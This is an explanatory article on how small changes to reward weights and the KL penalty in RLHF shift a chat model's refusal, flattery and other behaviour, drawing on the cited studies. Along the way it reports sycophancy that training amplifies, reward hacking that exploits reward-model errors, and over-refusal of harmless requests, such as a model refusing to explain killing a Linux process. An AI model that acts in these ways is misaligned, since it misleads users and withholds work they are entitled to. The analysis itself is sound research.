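# How sensitive aligned behavior is to small changes in reward weights and regularization coefficients

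## Reward weights, KL penalties and what counts as a small change

Developers fine-tune chat models to give correct and useful answers, refuse dangerous requests, be honest and avoid flattery. They turn each goal into a score that training pushes upward. A reward weight sets how much each score counts, and the KL coefficient sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. Sensitivity is how much a measured behavior, such as the share of safe requests that a model declines, changes when a developer changes a reward weight or the KL coefficient.

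In May 2025, OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* after withdrawing an update that had made its GPT-4o model flatter users. The company wrote that the choice of reward signals and their relative weighting "shapes the behavior we get at the end ..."

### How the training works

A pretrained language model only continues text. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a base version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model, prompted for the name of the US president in 2006. It names George W. Bush and then drifts into gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Supervised fine-tuning fixes much of this by training the model on prompts paired with good responses, written by people or other models, so that those responses become more probable. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) show in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that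 this method gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an example the same weight. The model learns to imitate the examples, but it doesn't learn which of two decent answers is better.

A reward model supplies that comparison. People, or another language model, pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers then train a network to give each response a single score, so that the gap between two scores predicts the choice. Under the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Only the gaps carry information because, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction.

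In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes responses to a large set of prompts and the reward models score them. Some scores come from simpler checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. Each update makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The model being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over responses for any prompt. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, usually the model produced by supervised fine-tuning.

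### The training objective

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, write the goal of this stage in a form that covers most recipes with several rewards. Without the extra constraints that they study, it is:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\sum_{k} w_k R_k(x,y)\Big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

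Here $x$ is a prompt from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is a response from the policy $\pi$, $R_k$ is the score from reward signal $k$, and $w_k$ is its reward weight. The second term subtracts a penalty equal to the KL coefficient $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. To compute the KL divergence, we take the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, then average over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the policy and the reference model give every response the same probability.

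Suppose the reference model refuses a borderline request 10% of the time and the trained policy refuses it half the time. If we treat "refuse" and "answer" as single responses, the KL divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51. With a KL coefficient β of 0.1, the penalty for this change is about 0.05 units of reward, and with β at 0.01 it is a tenth of that. If a safety reward with a weight of 0.5 scores refusals one unit above answers, the change adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 units of reward. It therefore raises the training objective under either β, and raises it more under the smaller one.

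Setting a reward weight to zero removes that reward's signal, and the behavior it would have shaped then depends on the reference model and the other rewards. A very large weight overwhelms the other rewards. *Safe RLHF* (2023), a study of training for helpfulness and harmlessness, includes runs with seven fixed weights on a harm penalty, from 0.01 to 100. The weights at both ends over-optimized one goal at the other's expense. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lists a dominant safety reward as the likely cause when a model refuses too often. Lambert recalls a chat model that refused to explain how to kill a Linux process on the grounds that killing is wrong. He traces such failures partly to the system prompt (the standing instructions a deployed model receives) and to the developer's guidelines for training data, so a high over-refusal rate alone does not prove that a reward weight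 was badly chosen.

At a very large β the policy barely leaves the reference model, so the reward weights hardly matter. At β = 0 nothing in the objective restrains the pursuit of reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of responses the reward model learned from, which are the only ones it scores accurately, and it preserves variety. Without the penalty, according to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), training can collapse onto a narrow set of responses that exploit the reward model's errors. Lambert reports that such runs produce repeated text, sudden switches of language, and tidy mathematical reasoning that ends in a badly wrong answer.

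By Lambert's account, most recipes that learn from human preferences still include the KL penalty in 2026, but some omit it. The recipe in the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) has no KL term in its reward and instead limits the size of each update. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) surveys software settings and notes that one popular training library, Prime-RL, seems to have dropped the term. A policy trained with β = 0 may therefore still be restrained. The learning rate and the number of training steps also limit how far a model drifts, so sensitivity tests of such recipes have to vary them.

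Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the objective above, for a single reward, so that a developer can train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, $y_w$ and $y_l$, by minimizing

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

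where σ is the function that turns a score gap into a probability. The β is the same β, with the same job. A version for two goals brings a weight back in. In multi-objective DPO, which Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, tested, the preference pairs come from one goal, and a small reward model for the other goal shifts the expression inside σ by an amount that depends on the weight.

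The mix of training prompts also acts as a weight, though it doesn't appear as a number in the formula. The objective averages over the prompts, so doubling the share that invite unsafe answers doubles their part of the average. This would make no difference to a policy that could choose its response to every prompt independently, since the best response to each prompt would stay the same. But a real network uses one set of parameters for all prompts, so the more common type of prompt has more influence on them. The recipe for *Llama 2* (2023) relied heavily on prompts to set the weight on safety. Meta trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, gave priority to the safety score on prompts tagged as likely to draw unsafe responses, and used a cutoff of 0.15 on that score to filter unsafe responses. The weight on safety in that recipe therefore depends on the tags and the cutoff.

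### Slopes, thresholds and interactions

$B(w, \beta)$ denotes a measured behavior, such as the percentage of safe requests that a model declines, after training with weight $w$ and KL coefficient $\beta$. Sensitivity can take three forms.

A slope is the change in $B$ divided by the change in the setting, for settings close together. *ProSR* (2026), on spatial reasoning in models that handle images and text, includes a small sweep of two reward weights, each set to 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 with everything else fixed. The average benchmark score moved from 68.5 to 69.3 to 69.0 for one weight and from 68.8 to 69.3 to 69.1 for the other, so both slopes are very shallow. But one of the error diagnostics in the same runs fell by a factor of eleven between the first two values of the second weight, from 0.0186 to 0.0017, and then rose to 0.0049. A recipe therefore has a separate sensitivity for each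 behavior measured, and an average score can stay nearly flat while one of those behaviors changes sharply.

A threshold is a value around which behavior changes sharply, with little change on either side. Thresholds are harder to establish than slopes because they take several closely spaced runs. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on training language models to write formal descriptions of workflows, contains a result that looks like a threshold. A reward function that gave 60% of its weight to correct syntax produced a syntax score of 0.662, against 0.926 under the study's best-performing reward function, even though that function gave syntax less weight. The researchers attribute the lower score to collapse onto a narrow kind of output that mostly broke the rules. Two reward functions are too few to locate a threshold, but runs with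 syntax at 40%, 45% and 50% might have shown whether the score fell suddenly or steadily.

An interaction is the part of a combined effect that the separate effects leave unexplained. For two changes it is

$$B_{\text{both}} - B_{\text{first only}} - B_{\text{second only}} + B_{\text{neither}}.$$

In a hypothetical example, over-refusal is 4% at the old settings, 5% after one change alone and 6% after another alone. If the effects were additive, making both changes would give 7%. A measured rate of 15% would mean an interaction of 8 percentage points, which could not have been predicted from testing each change separately. OpenAI described something similar in the GPT-4o update, whose component changes had each looked beneficial when tested alone.

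### Small in which units?

A "slight" change to a weight can mean at least three things: a change of 10%, a change of 0.01, or a change that shifts the total reward by some fraction of a standard deviation. These may coincide for one recipe, but they differ widely across recipes. The rows below show this for a few published settings, each of which is doubled.

| Setting | Values | Absolute difference |
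|---|---|---|
| β for larger and smaller models, *Llama 2* | 0.005 and 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Weight on a reasoning reward, *ProSR* | 0.05 and 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Weight on harm, *Safe RLHF* | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| Weight on harm, *Safe RLHF* | 5 and 10 | 5 |

The largest absolute difference is a thousand times the smallest. Adding 0.01 to the harm weight of 10 would increase it by 0.1%, while adding 0.01 to the β of 0.01 would double it.

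When the weights must sum to one, as in the formulation of Li and colleagues, the same percentage change in a weight can change the ratio between the weights by different amounts. Raising one of two weights by 10%, from 0.50 to 0.55, lowers the other to 0.45 and moves their ratio from 1 to 1.22. Raising it by 10% from 0.90 to 0.99 moves the ratio from 9 to 99. Equal steps in the weight also have unequal effects in multi-objective DPO, where the formula used by Tsoi and Dönmez divides the whole expression inside σ by the weight. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the resulting multiplier from 10 to 5, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 cuts it from 1.25 to 1.11.

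The effect of a reward weight also depends on the scale of the reward it multiplies. Two reward models trained on different data can have very different spreads. If one model's scores typically vary by 0.2 and another's by 4, equal reward weights give the second twenty times the effective weight, meaning its actual influence on training. The best policy depends only on the ratios among the reward weights and β. Multiplying them all by ten leaves it unchanged, and doubling all the reward weights has the same effect as halving β. A reported β of 0.01 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the rewards.

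Researchers deal with this by rescaling the rewards. Meta whitened its reward scores for *Llama 2* (put them on a standard scale), partly to balance them against the KL penalty. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) ran the untrained policy over all the training prompts, estimated the mean and standard deviation of each reward model's scores, and normalized the scores before comparing β = 0.01 with β = 0.02. Rescaling helps a good deal, but "one standard deviation" remains ambiguous. Rafailov and colleagues proved that adding an amount to the reward that depends only on the prompt leaves the best policy unchanged. Some prompts get low scores whatever the response, which widens the overall standard deviation without giving the policy any reason to prefer one response to another. The spread among responses to the same prompt is more relevant, but it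 changes as the policy changes.

The effect of a given β can also depend on the training algorithm. Wang and colleagues describe how PPO, the older standard method, includes the KL penalty in the reward, while the newer GRPO scores each response relative to a group of responses to the same prompt and applies the penalty separately. Multiplying every reward by ten makes the penalty ten times weaker relative to the reward in PPO, but doesn't change the balance in the usual version of GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation. Copying β = 0.01 from one kind of recipe to the other therefore doesn't preserve the relative strength of the penalty.

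One way to avoid this problem is to hold constant how far the policy moves. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) varied the weight between helpfulness and harmlessness and fixed a target KL divergence of 0.1 instead of fixing β, so that models trained with different weights would be fairly comparable. This measures something slightly different from the effect of changing the weight with β fixed, which can alter both the direction and the distance of the policy's movement. Both affect the model a developer releases.

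### Can a developer predict the result?

In practice, it matters whether a developer who changes these numbers can predict what the model will do. Tsoi and Dönmez tested a version of this question with seven pairs of goals, each including helpfulness. Before training, they made two easy measurements of each pair. They measured how often the goals favored different responses in the data, and how closely the reference model's scores on the two goals rose and fell together. Then they trained models at several weights.

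On HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings, the measurements largely predicted the effect of the weights. Helpfulness and correctness ratings disagreed on under 3% of pairs, and both qualities improved at every weight. Helpfulness and brevity disagreed on 77% of pairs, and changing the weight improved one and worsened the other. The predictions failed on UltraFeedback, which has ratings by GPT-4. The correlations there were high, between 0.81 and 0.88, so both goals should have improved together, but at every weight the trained models scored below the reference model on the second goal.

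Part of that failure came from the scoring. The trained models had become long-winded and repetitive, with responses of up to about 970 words. When the researchers suppressed repetition during generation, scores on both goals rose by 0.10 to 0.15 without a change to any weight. They also trained only one model per weight, with a single random seed, so some of the small differences between neighboring weights could be due to chance.

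## When a small change should matter in theory

Tsoi and Dönmez predicted the effect of reward weights from correlations in their data, with mixed success. The objective itself offers a more exact starting point, because the policy that maximizes it has a formula. If training could set the probability of every response to every prompt freely, the best policy would be

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)},\qquad r(x,y)=\sum_k w_k R_k(x,y).$$

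Here $r$ is the total reward, and $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to 1. The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory from the 2000s, and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. Dymetman (2026) gives a short proof in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. For any policy π, the objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. The first term is the same for all policies, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π\*, so no other policy does as well.

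When we compare two responses $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(b\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b\mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,a)-r(x,b)}{\beta}\right).$$

β sets the scale for reward differences. If $a$ outscores $b$ by β, its odds against $b$ rise by a factor of about 2.7. A lead of 0.1 has that effect at β = 0.1, but at β = 0.01 the same lead multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

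The effect of a small change in β also depends on the reference model. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on long chains of reasoning, proves that the optimal policy stays close to the reference model when rewarded responses are rare enough. The two policies' probabilities for any set of responses differ by at most $(e^{R_{\max}/\beta}-1)\,p$, where $p$ is the reference model's chance of earning any reward and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. Suppose $p$ is one in a million and success earns 1 point. In theory, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the optimal policy's success rate from about 2% to 99.8%. A real run learns from sampled responses and would almost never sample a success, so its success rate would probably stay near zero at both settings.

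### The slope of a behavior

Let $f$ be any behavior that we can score response by response, such as 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer. Differentiating the formula gives its slopes:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[f]}{\partial w_i}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f,R_i)}{\beta},\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[f]}{\partial \beta}=-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f,r)}{\beta^2}.$$

Each covariance is taken across the optimal policy's responses to a single prompt, then averaged over prompts. Covariances appear because a small increase in $w_i$ changes the log-probability of each response in proportion to the difference between its score on $R_i$ and the average score for that prompt.

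How much a behavior changes with a reward weight depends on whether responses that show the behavior also tend to score higher on that reward. If they do, raising the weight makes the behavior more common, and the effect is larger when the regularization coefficient β is smaller. This can happen even if no reward targets the behavior. For example, if flattering responses tend to be longer and a reward model gives longer responses higher scores, increasing that model's weight produces more flattery.

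The slope for β is −Cov(f, r)/β², where f measures the behavior and r is the total reward. Raising β therefore makes a behavior less common if it tends to occur with high total reward, and more common if it tends to occur with low. For a proportional change in β, the slope is −Cov(f, r)/β.

For a yes-or-no behavior that occurs with probability $p$, the covariance equals $p(1-p)$ times the difference in average reward between responses with and without it. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the behavior occurs half the time and about 0.01 when it occurs 1% of the time. For the same difference in reward, the refusal rate is therefore about 25 times as sensitive on a prompt that the policy refuses half the time as on one that it refuses 1% of the time.

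*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) applies the same mathematics to models that agree with a user's false belief. It shows that the factor $p(1-p)$ appears in the whole change from the reference model to the optimal policy, not just in the slope. So if the reference model almost always corrects the user, training barely changes that behavior.

They also prove that the direction of the change can reverse as β falls. Suppose half of the reference model's responses agree with a false claim and half correct it. Every correction scores 0.3. Nine in ten of the agreeing responses score 0, and the rest, which are unusually charming, score 1. Agreement earns less on average, so at β = 1 it falls from 50% to about 46%. At β = 0.1 it rises to 99%, because the exponential gives most of the weight to the few responses that score 1. A developer who tried only large values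 of β would conclude that this reward discourages sycophancy.

*Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the KL divergence between the optimal policies for two reward functions. The divergence is at most the variance of the difference between the rewards, divided by the square of the regularization coefficient β and multiplied by a factor that is about one half when the rewards differ only slightly.

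### A prompt near the boundary

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a refusal and an answer, and the reference model gives each half the time. Refusing scores one point more on a safety reward, and answering scores one point more on a helpfulness reward. The safety weight is $w$ and the helpfulness weight is $1-w$. Refusing then leads by $2w-1$ in total reward, and the optimal policy refuses with probability

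$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(2w-1)/\beta}}.$$

| Safety weight | Refusal at β = 0.1 | Refusal at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 12% | almost 0% |
| 0.48 | 40% | 2% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.52 | 60% | 98% |
| 0.60 | 88% | almost 100% |

Moving the safety weight from 0.48 to 0.52 raises the refusal rate by 20 percentage points at β = 0.1 and by 96 at β = 0.01. At β = 0.01, moving it from 0.60 to 0.64 would have no measurable effect. The refusal rate rises from 10% to 90% over a range of weights about 2.2β wide, which is 0.22 at β = 0.1 and 0.022 at β = 0.01. A sweep in steps of 0.05 would put at most one run inside the narrower range.

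The effect of β depends on the safety weight. At a weight of 0.50, the two total rewards are equal and changing β has no effect. Lowering β raises refusal when the weight is above 0.50 and reduces it when the weight is below. The interaction is large in this example. Starting from a weight of 0.50 and β = 0.1, lowering β to 0.01 alone leaves the refusal rate unchanged, and raising the weight to 0.52 alone adds 10 percentage points. Making both changes adds 48 points.

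The threshold also depends on the reference model. If that model refuses 10% of the time instead of half, refusing and answering become equally likely at a weight of about 0.61 for β = 0.1 and 0.51 for β = 0.01. Dymetman makes a similar point about rewards of 1 for a valid response and 0 for an invalid one. For 90% of the optimal policy's responses to be valid, β must be about 0.23 if the reference model's responses are valid 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if they are valid half the time. So a β that works well for one starting model can be much too strong or too weak for another.

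### Smooth averages, abrupt prompts

Real prompts differ in how strongly each reward favors refusing, so their thresholds differ too. If a benchmark's prompts are like the one above but have thresholds spread evenly between safety weights of 0.30 and 0.70, moving the weight from 0.48 to 0.52 raises the average refusal rate from 45% to 55%. The average barely depends on β, so the increase is the same at β = 0.1 and β = 0.01.

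Individual prompts behave very differently at the two values of β. A tenth of them have thresholds between 0.48 and 0.52. At β = 0.01, the refusal rate on those prompts rises by 83 points on average, and most of the others hardly change. At β = 0.1, it rises by 19 points, and smaller changes on many other prompts account for the rest of the change in the benchmark average. If the prompts that flip share a topic, such as drug doses, people who ask about it will find that the model has stopped answering, even though the benchmark average has changed smoothly by ten points. In experiments on the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, refusal thresholds also differ between prompts.

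The average refusal rate can also jump if a benchmark consists of near-copies of one prompt. Their thresholds would be close together, so the average would change about as sharply as the rate for a single prompt. To find out which case applies, a developer has to record the refusal rate for each prompt.

### Ties and cliffs

In these examples behavior changes smoothly, though sometimes very fast. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves that it can jump when training has no penalty. The paper treats writing a response as a series of choices, in which the policy picks one token at a time. Each token of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, which is below 1. The optimal value of a token is the total discounted reward that follows if every later choice is the best one.

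If no reward changes by more than ε, no optimal value changes by more than ε/(1−γ). If one token has strictly the highest value at every step, and this remains true for all nearby rewards, then with a finite vocabulary a small enough change to the reward also leaves the policy's choices unchanged.

This stability disappears when two tokens tie for the highest value. Xu adds ε to the second token's value and derives a reward function that produces the new values and differs from the original by at most (1+γ)ε. However small ε is, the second token is now the only best choice, so a policy that always chose the first must switch. A policy that divided its probability equally among $m$ tied tokens must move $(m-1)/m$ of it, which is at least half, to the one whose value was raised.

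Ties are common when the reward only checks whether the final answer is right. A short proof, a rambling one and a guess with an invented justification all earn the same score. Any small extra reward can then break the tie. A developer can use this deliberately by adding a bonus for brevity, but a small accidental bias in a reward model can have the same effect. Xu also reports training runs in which a slight edit to one reward model shifted safety scores widely. These results fit the theory but don't establish that a tie was the cause.

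One of Xu's examples of a tie-breaker is Aggarwal and Welleck's method for controlling the length of a model's reasoning. It gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts 0.0003 for each token by which the response misses a requested length. A response 1,000 tokens off target loses 0.3 points, and at about 3,300 tokens the penalty cancels the reward for a correct answer. In Xu's theorems, the size of a change is the largest difference it makes to the reward anywhere, so this penalty is a large change. The example is therefore good evidence that a tiny coefficient can have a big effect, but weak evidence for a cliff, where a small change in reward causes a large change in behavior.

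Entropy regularization restores continuity. It adds a bonus, with coefficient α, for spreading probability over several tokens. Xu proves that a reward change of at most ε then shifts the policy's probability for any set of next tokens by at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)}.$$

The drawback is that the policy always gives some probability to tokens that are not the best. The KL penalty also smooths the policy, since π\* is a smooth function of the weights for any β above zero. When responses have equal rewards, the penalty lets them share probability, so the policy doesn't have to pick one. Dymetman shows that, with valid-or-invalid rewards, the optimal policy approaches the reference model with invalid responses removed and the relative proportions of valid ones unchanged as β approaches zero.

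Behavior can change continuously with the reward and still be sensitive to it. In the refusal example, the reference model gives both responses equal probability, so the KL penalty amounts to an entropy bonus with α = β. There is only one choice to make, so γ is 0. Moving the safety weight from 0.48 to 0.52 changes the total reward of each response by 0.04. At β = 0.1, Xu's bound allows a shift of 20 percentage points, almost exactly the true shift. At β = 0.01, it allows 200 points, which rules out nothing. The guarantee is weaker still for long responses. With α = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 5,000 times the reward change, so it rules out nothing once the reward changes by 0.0002.

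The length penalty is another example of this difference in degree. Suppose the reference model finds two correct responses equally likely, but one misses the requested length by 10 more tokens, which lowers its reward by 0.003. Without a KL or entropy term, the optimal policy always chooses the better response. At β = 0.01, the better response is only 1.35 times as likely as the other. If the difference is 1,000 tokens, it is about ten trillion times as likely at the same β, so in practice the smooth formula is as abrupt as having no KL or entropy term.

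### How closely real training follows the formula

The formula describes the end point of perfect optimization. Real training stops after a limited number of updates, learns from samples, and adjusts a network that cannot represent every possible distribution. Several papers from 2026 measure how much this matters.

Song and Zhu (2026, *Potential emergence in LLM agents*) tested the formula directly on a 9-billion-parameter model. They trained it to choose the next item from a short menu, with seven options in a safety-testing task and four in a physics task. The reward for each item was fixed in advance. They used the formula to predict how every probability would change, based on the model's choices before this training. The predictions correlated with the measured changes at 0.76 in the safety task and 0.89 in the physics task.

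To match the size of the changes, though, they had to use a β about 3.0 times the nominal value in one task and 3.5 times in the other. They attribute this gap to training that stopped short of the optimum. When they varied the KL coefficient in the safety task, the gap nearly vanished at coefficients of 1.5 and above. So the formula overstated the effect of training most at small β, where it also predicts the greatest sensitivity. Menus of a few options are also a much easier test of the formula than free text.

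In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the covariance slope on written responses. They edited a reward model to give more or less reward for features such as headers and lists, computed the covariance between each feature and the change in reward, and then carried out 54 training runs on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Changing a reward weight is a special case of such an edit, since it adds a multiple of one reward signal to the total.

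The covariance correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which its prediction had the same sign at every starting policy. It also explained 82% of the variation in how far headers, lists and length moved over 200 steps, after the researchers fitted one multiplier for each feature. At the exact optimum, the multiplier would be 1/β, which is 200 for their β of 0.005. The fitted multipliers were between 41 and 49, so the theory overstated the absolute size of the changes by a factor of more than four.

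An equation in the same paper describes training that is still under way. After $t$ steps at learning speed η, a change Δr in the reward shifts the behavior by about

$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta\beta t}}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}(f,\Delta r).$$

Early in training, this is close to ηt times the covariance, and β drops out. Later, the shift levels off at the covariance divided by β. In a short run, the learning rate and the number of steps therefore determine how much a reward weight matters, and a test of β may show almost no effect because training ended too soon.

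Wang, Zhang and colleagues checked this by raising the reward for formatting at three values of β and training for 400 steps. The response began at nearly the same speed at all three. Its fitted final level was 7.4 at β = 0.0025, 6.0 at 0.005 and 3.9 at 0.01, whereas under the exact formula it would halve each time β doubled. They conjecture that the optimization process acts like an extra KL penalty, with a coefficient of about 0.0065 in this experiment. If that is right, halving β from 0.0025 would reduce the total penalty by only 14%.

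So far, the conjecture holds in only one direction. A later test with equal increases and cuts in the reward for formatting gave an extra coefficient of 0.0029 after an increase and zero after a cut. By step 200 of the main runs, policies whose reward for headers had been lowered had moved two to three times as far as forecast. The slope is therefore less reliable for a developer who lowers a reward weight than for one who raises it.

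Two training procedures with the same theoretical optimum can also produce different models, because the path training takes affects quality too. Some developers periodically reset the reference model to the current policy. If each round reached its exact optimum, $k$ rounds at a given β would give the same result as training once at β/k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared the two approaches. The reward model's scores matched, but true reward was significantly higher with resets.

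The training algorithm also matters, because PPO and GRPO optimize stand-ins for the objective, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out. According to *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025), GRPO doesn't use the exponential rule to combine the reward and reference model. Because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within a group, the KL penalty loses influence as the policy concentrates on one response. The covariance is still useful under GRPO. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues repeated their factorial runs with GRPO and rescaled the covariance forecast to match, it explained 75% of the response.

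A network's limits can turn a gradual change into a collapse in variety. Dymetman built a toy model that writes sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, but the model chooses each token by looking only at the one before it, so it cannot reproduce the filtered reference model. It put 97% of its probability on three of the nine valid sequences at β = 0.2, and 97% on one sequence at β = 0.1. The exact formula would have preserved the variety at both settings.

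Without a KL penalty, the starting model tends to break the ties. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds in theory that training then collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training with a checker that makes mistakes, and finds that the share of good responses goes to 0 or 1 if β is zero but settles in between if β is positive. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward collapse to maximizing average reward. A KL penalty opposes that pressure but doesn't remove it, so its coefficient needs careful tuning.

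The exact formulas all leave out noise. Xu acknowledges that the theorems concern true optima, while each training update depends on a random batch of prompts and responses. Near a tie, that randomness may push two runs with identical settings toward different behaviors.

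## Measuring run-to-run variation first

Suppose a developer trains one model with a safety weight of 0.48 and another with 0.52, and over-refusal rises from 6% to 11%. The weight may have caused the increase, but two models trained at 0.48 might also have differed by 5 points, because chance affects training, the responses a model gives, and the scores those responses get. To tell these explanations apart, the developer first has to train several models at the same setting, for at least one setting, and measure how much their results differ.

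In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe measuring run-to-run variation late. They had fine-tuned an Alibaba model to reason in Greek, and its accuracy wouldn't improve, so they built five more training corpora. Then they retrained one configuration and changed only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. Accuracy changed by 7.7 points, more than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, and they had to discard five conclusions they had already written down.

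### Three sources of spread

The training seed sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new parameters. In reinforcement learning, the policy also learns from responses it samples itself, so an early lucky response can influence the rest of training.

The second source of variation is the sampling of responses after training. A chat model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four models on 876 harmful prompts, with five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, responses to 18–28% of the prompts fell into more than one category (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance). For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four models, a single response agreed with the verdict from many samples 98.7% of the time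 at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, and 90.3% at temperature 1.

Some randomness remains even at temperature 0, because the way a server groups requests affects rounding. In repeated evaluations for *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), 12–58% of responses were identical and 1.0–4.3% of verdicts flipped. Most of the flips cancelled out in the averages.

The third source is the judge or benchmark. A benchmark includes only a sample of the possible prompts, and Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the resulting variation data noise. In Wang's example, two models get 50 and 52 out of 100 true-or-false questions right. Another 100 questions would typically move either score by about 5 points, even if each model always gave the same answer to a given question. Testing every model on the same prompts removes much of this noise from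 the comparison, because similar models tend to struggle with the same questions.

Developers often use a language model as the judge, and it may score the same response differently each time. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small judges scored the same responses to 29 questions 50 times, and 44.7% of the variance in scores came from the judges' randomness. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle images, found little change in average scores when a judge scored the same outputs three times. Both results can hold because random errors mostly cancel in an average over many responses.

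A judge's consistent errors don't average out. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, each judge's scores were repeatable but wrong in a direction specific to that judge. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared six judges on about 350 safety prompts and found that they often contradicted one another. Developers should therefore use the same judge for every run. A constant bias then cancels when two settings are compared, but a bias that depends on the style of the answers may not. If a judge mistakes long, cautious answers for refusals, a reward weight that makes answers longer will appear to increase over-refusal.

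To separate the three sources, a developer can score saved responses again, then generate new responses from the same model, then retrain. If the prompts stay fixed, each model gives $k$ responses per prompt and the judge scores each response $m$ times, the variance of a model's measured score is roughly

$$\sigma_{\text{train}}^2+\frac{\sigma_{\text{sample}}^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{judge}}^2}{km}.$$

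Each σ is the standard deviation that one source of variation would cause with one response per prompt and one score per response. Extra responses and extra scores shrink the last two terms, but only more training runs can average out the first, which is the effect of the training seed.

### Cases with wide variation

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, looked at the first two sources. They fine-tuned small open models on ordinary instructions that included no safety questions, then counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. Testing the same fine-tuned model five times at a temperature of 0.7 gave visibly different scores. They also trained each model five times with different seeds. The harmfulness score varied most for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, ranging from 0.73 to 0.82.

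With 440 prompts and one response to each, sampling alone would give a standard deviation of at most about 2 points at these rates. The range across five tests would then average about 5 points, so the training seed probably accounts for a good part of the 9-point range. That range was also the widest of many. Fraser and colleagues could still conclude that fine-tuning made models more harmful, because this happened in every case. Their comparison of temperatures was less secure. The Llama models were more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher with only one model might have found the opposite.

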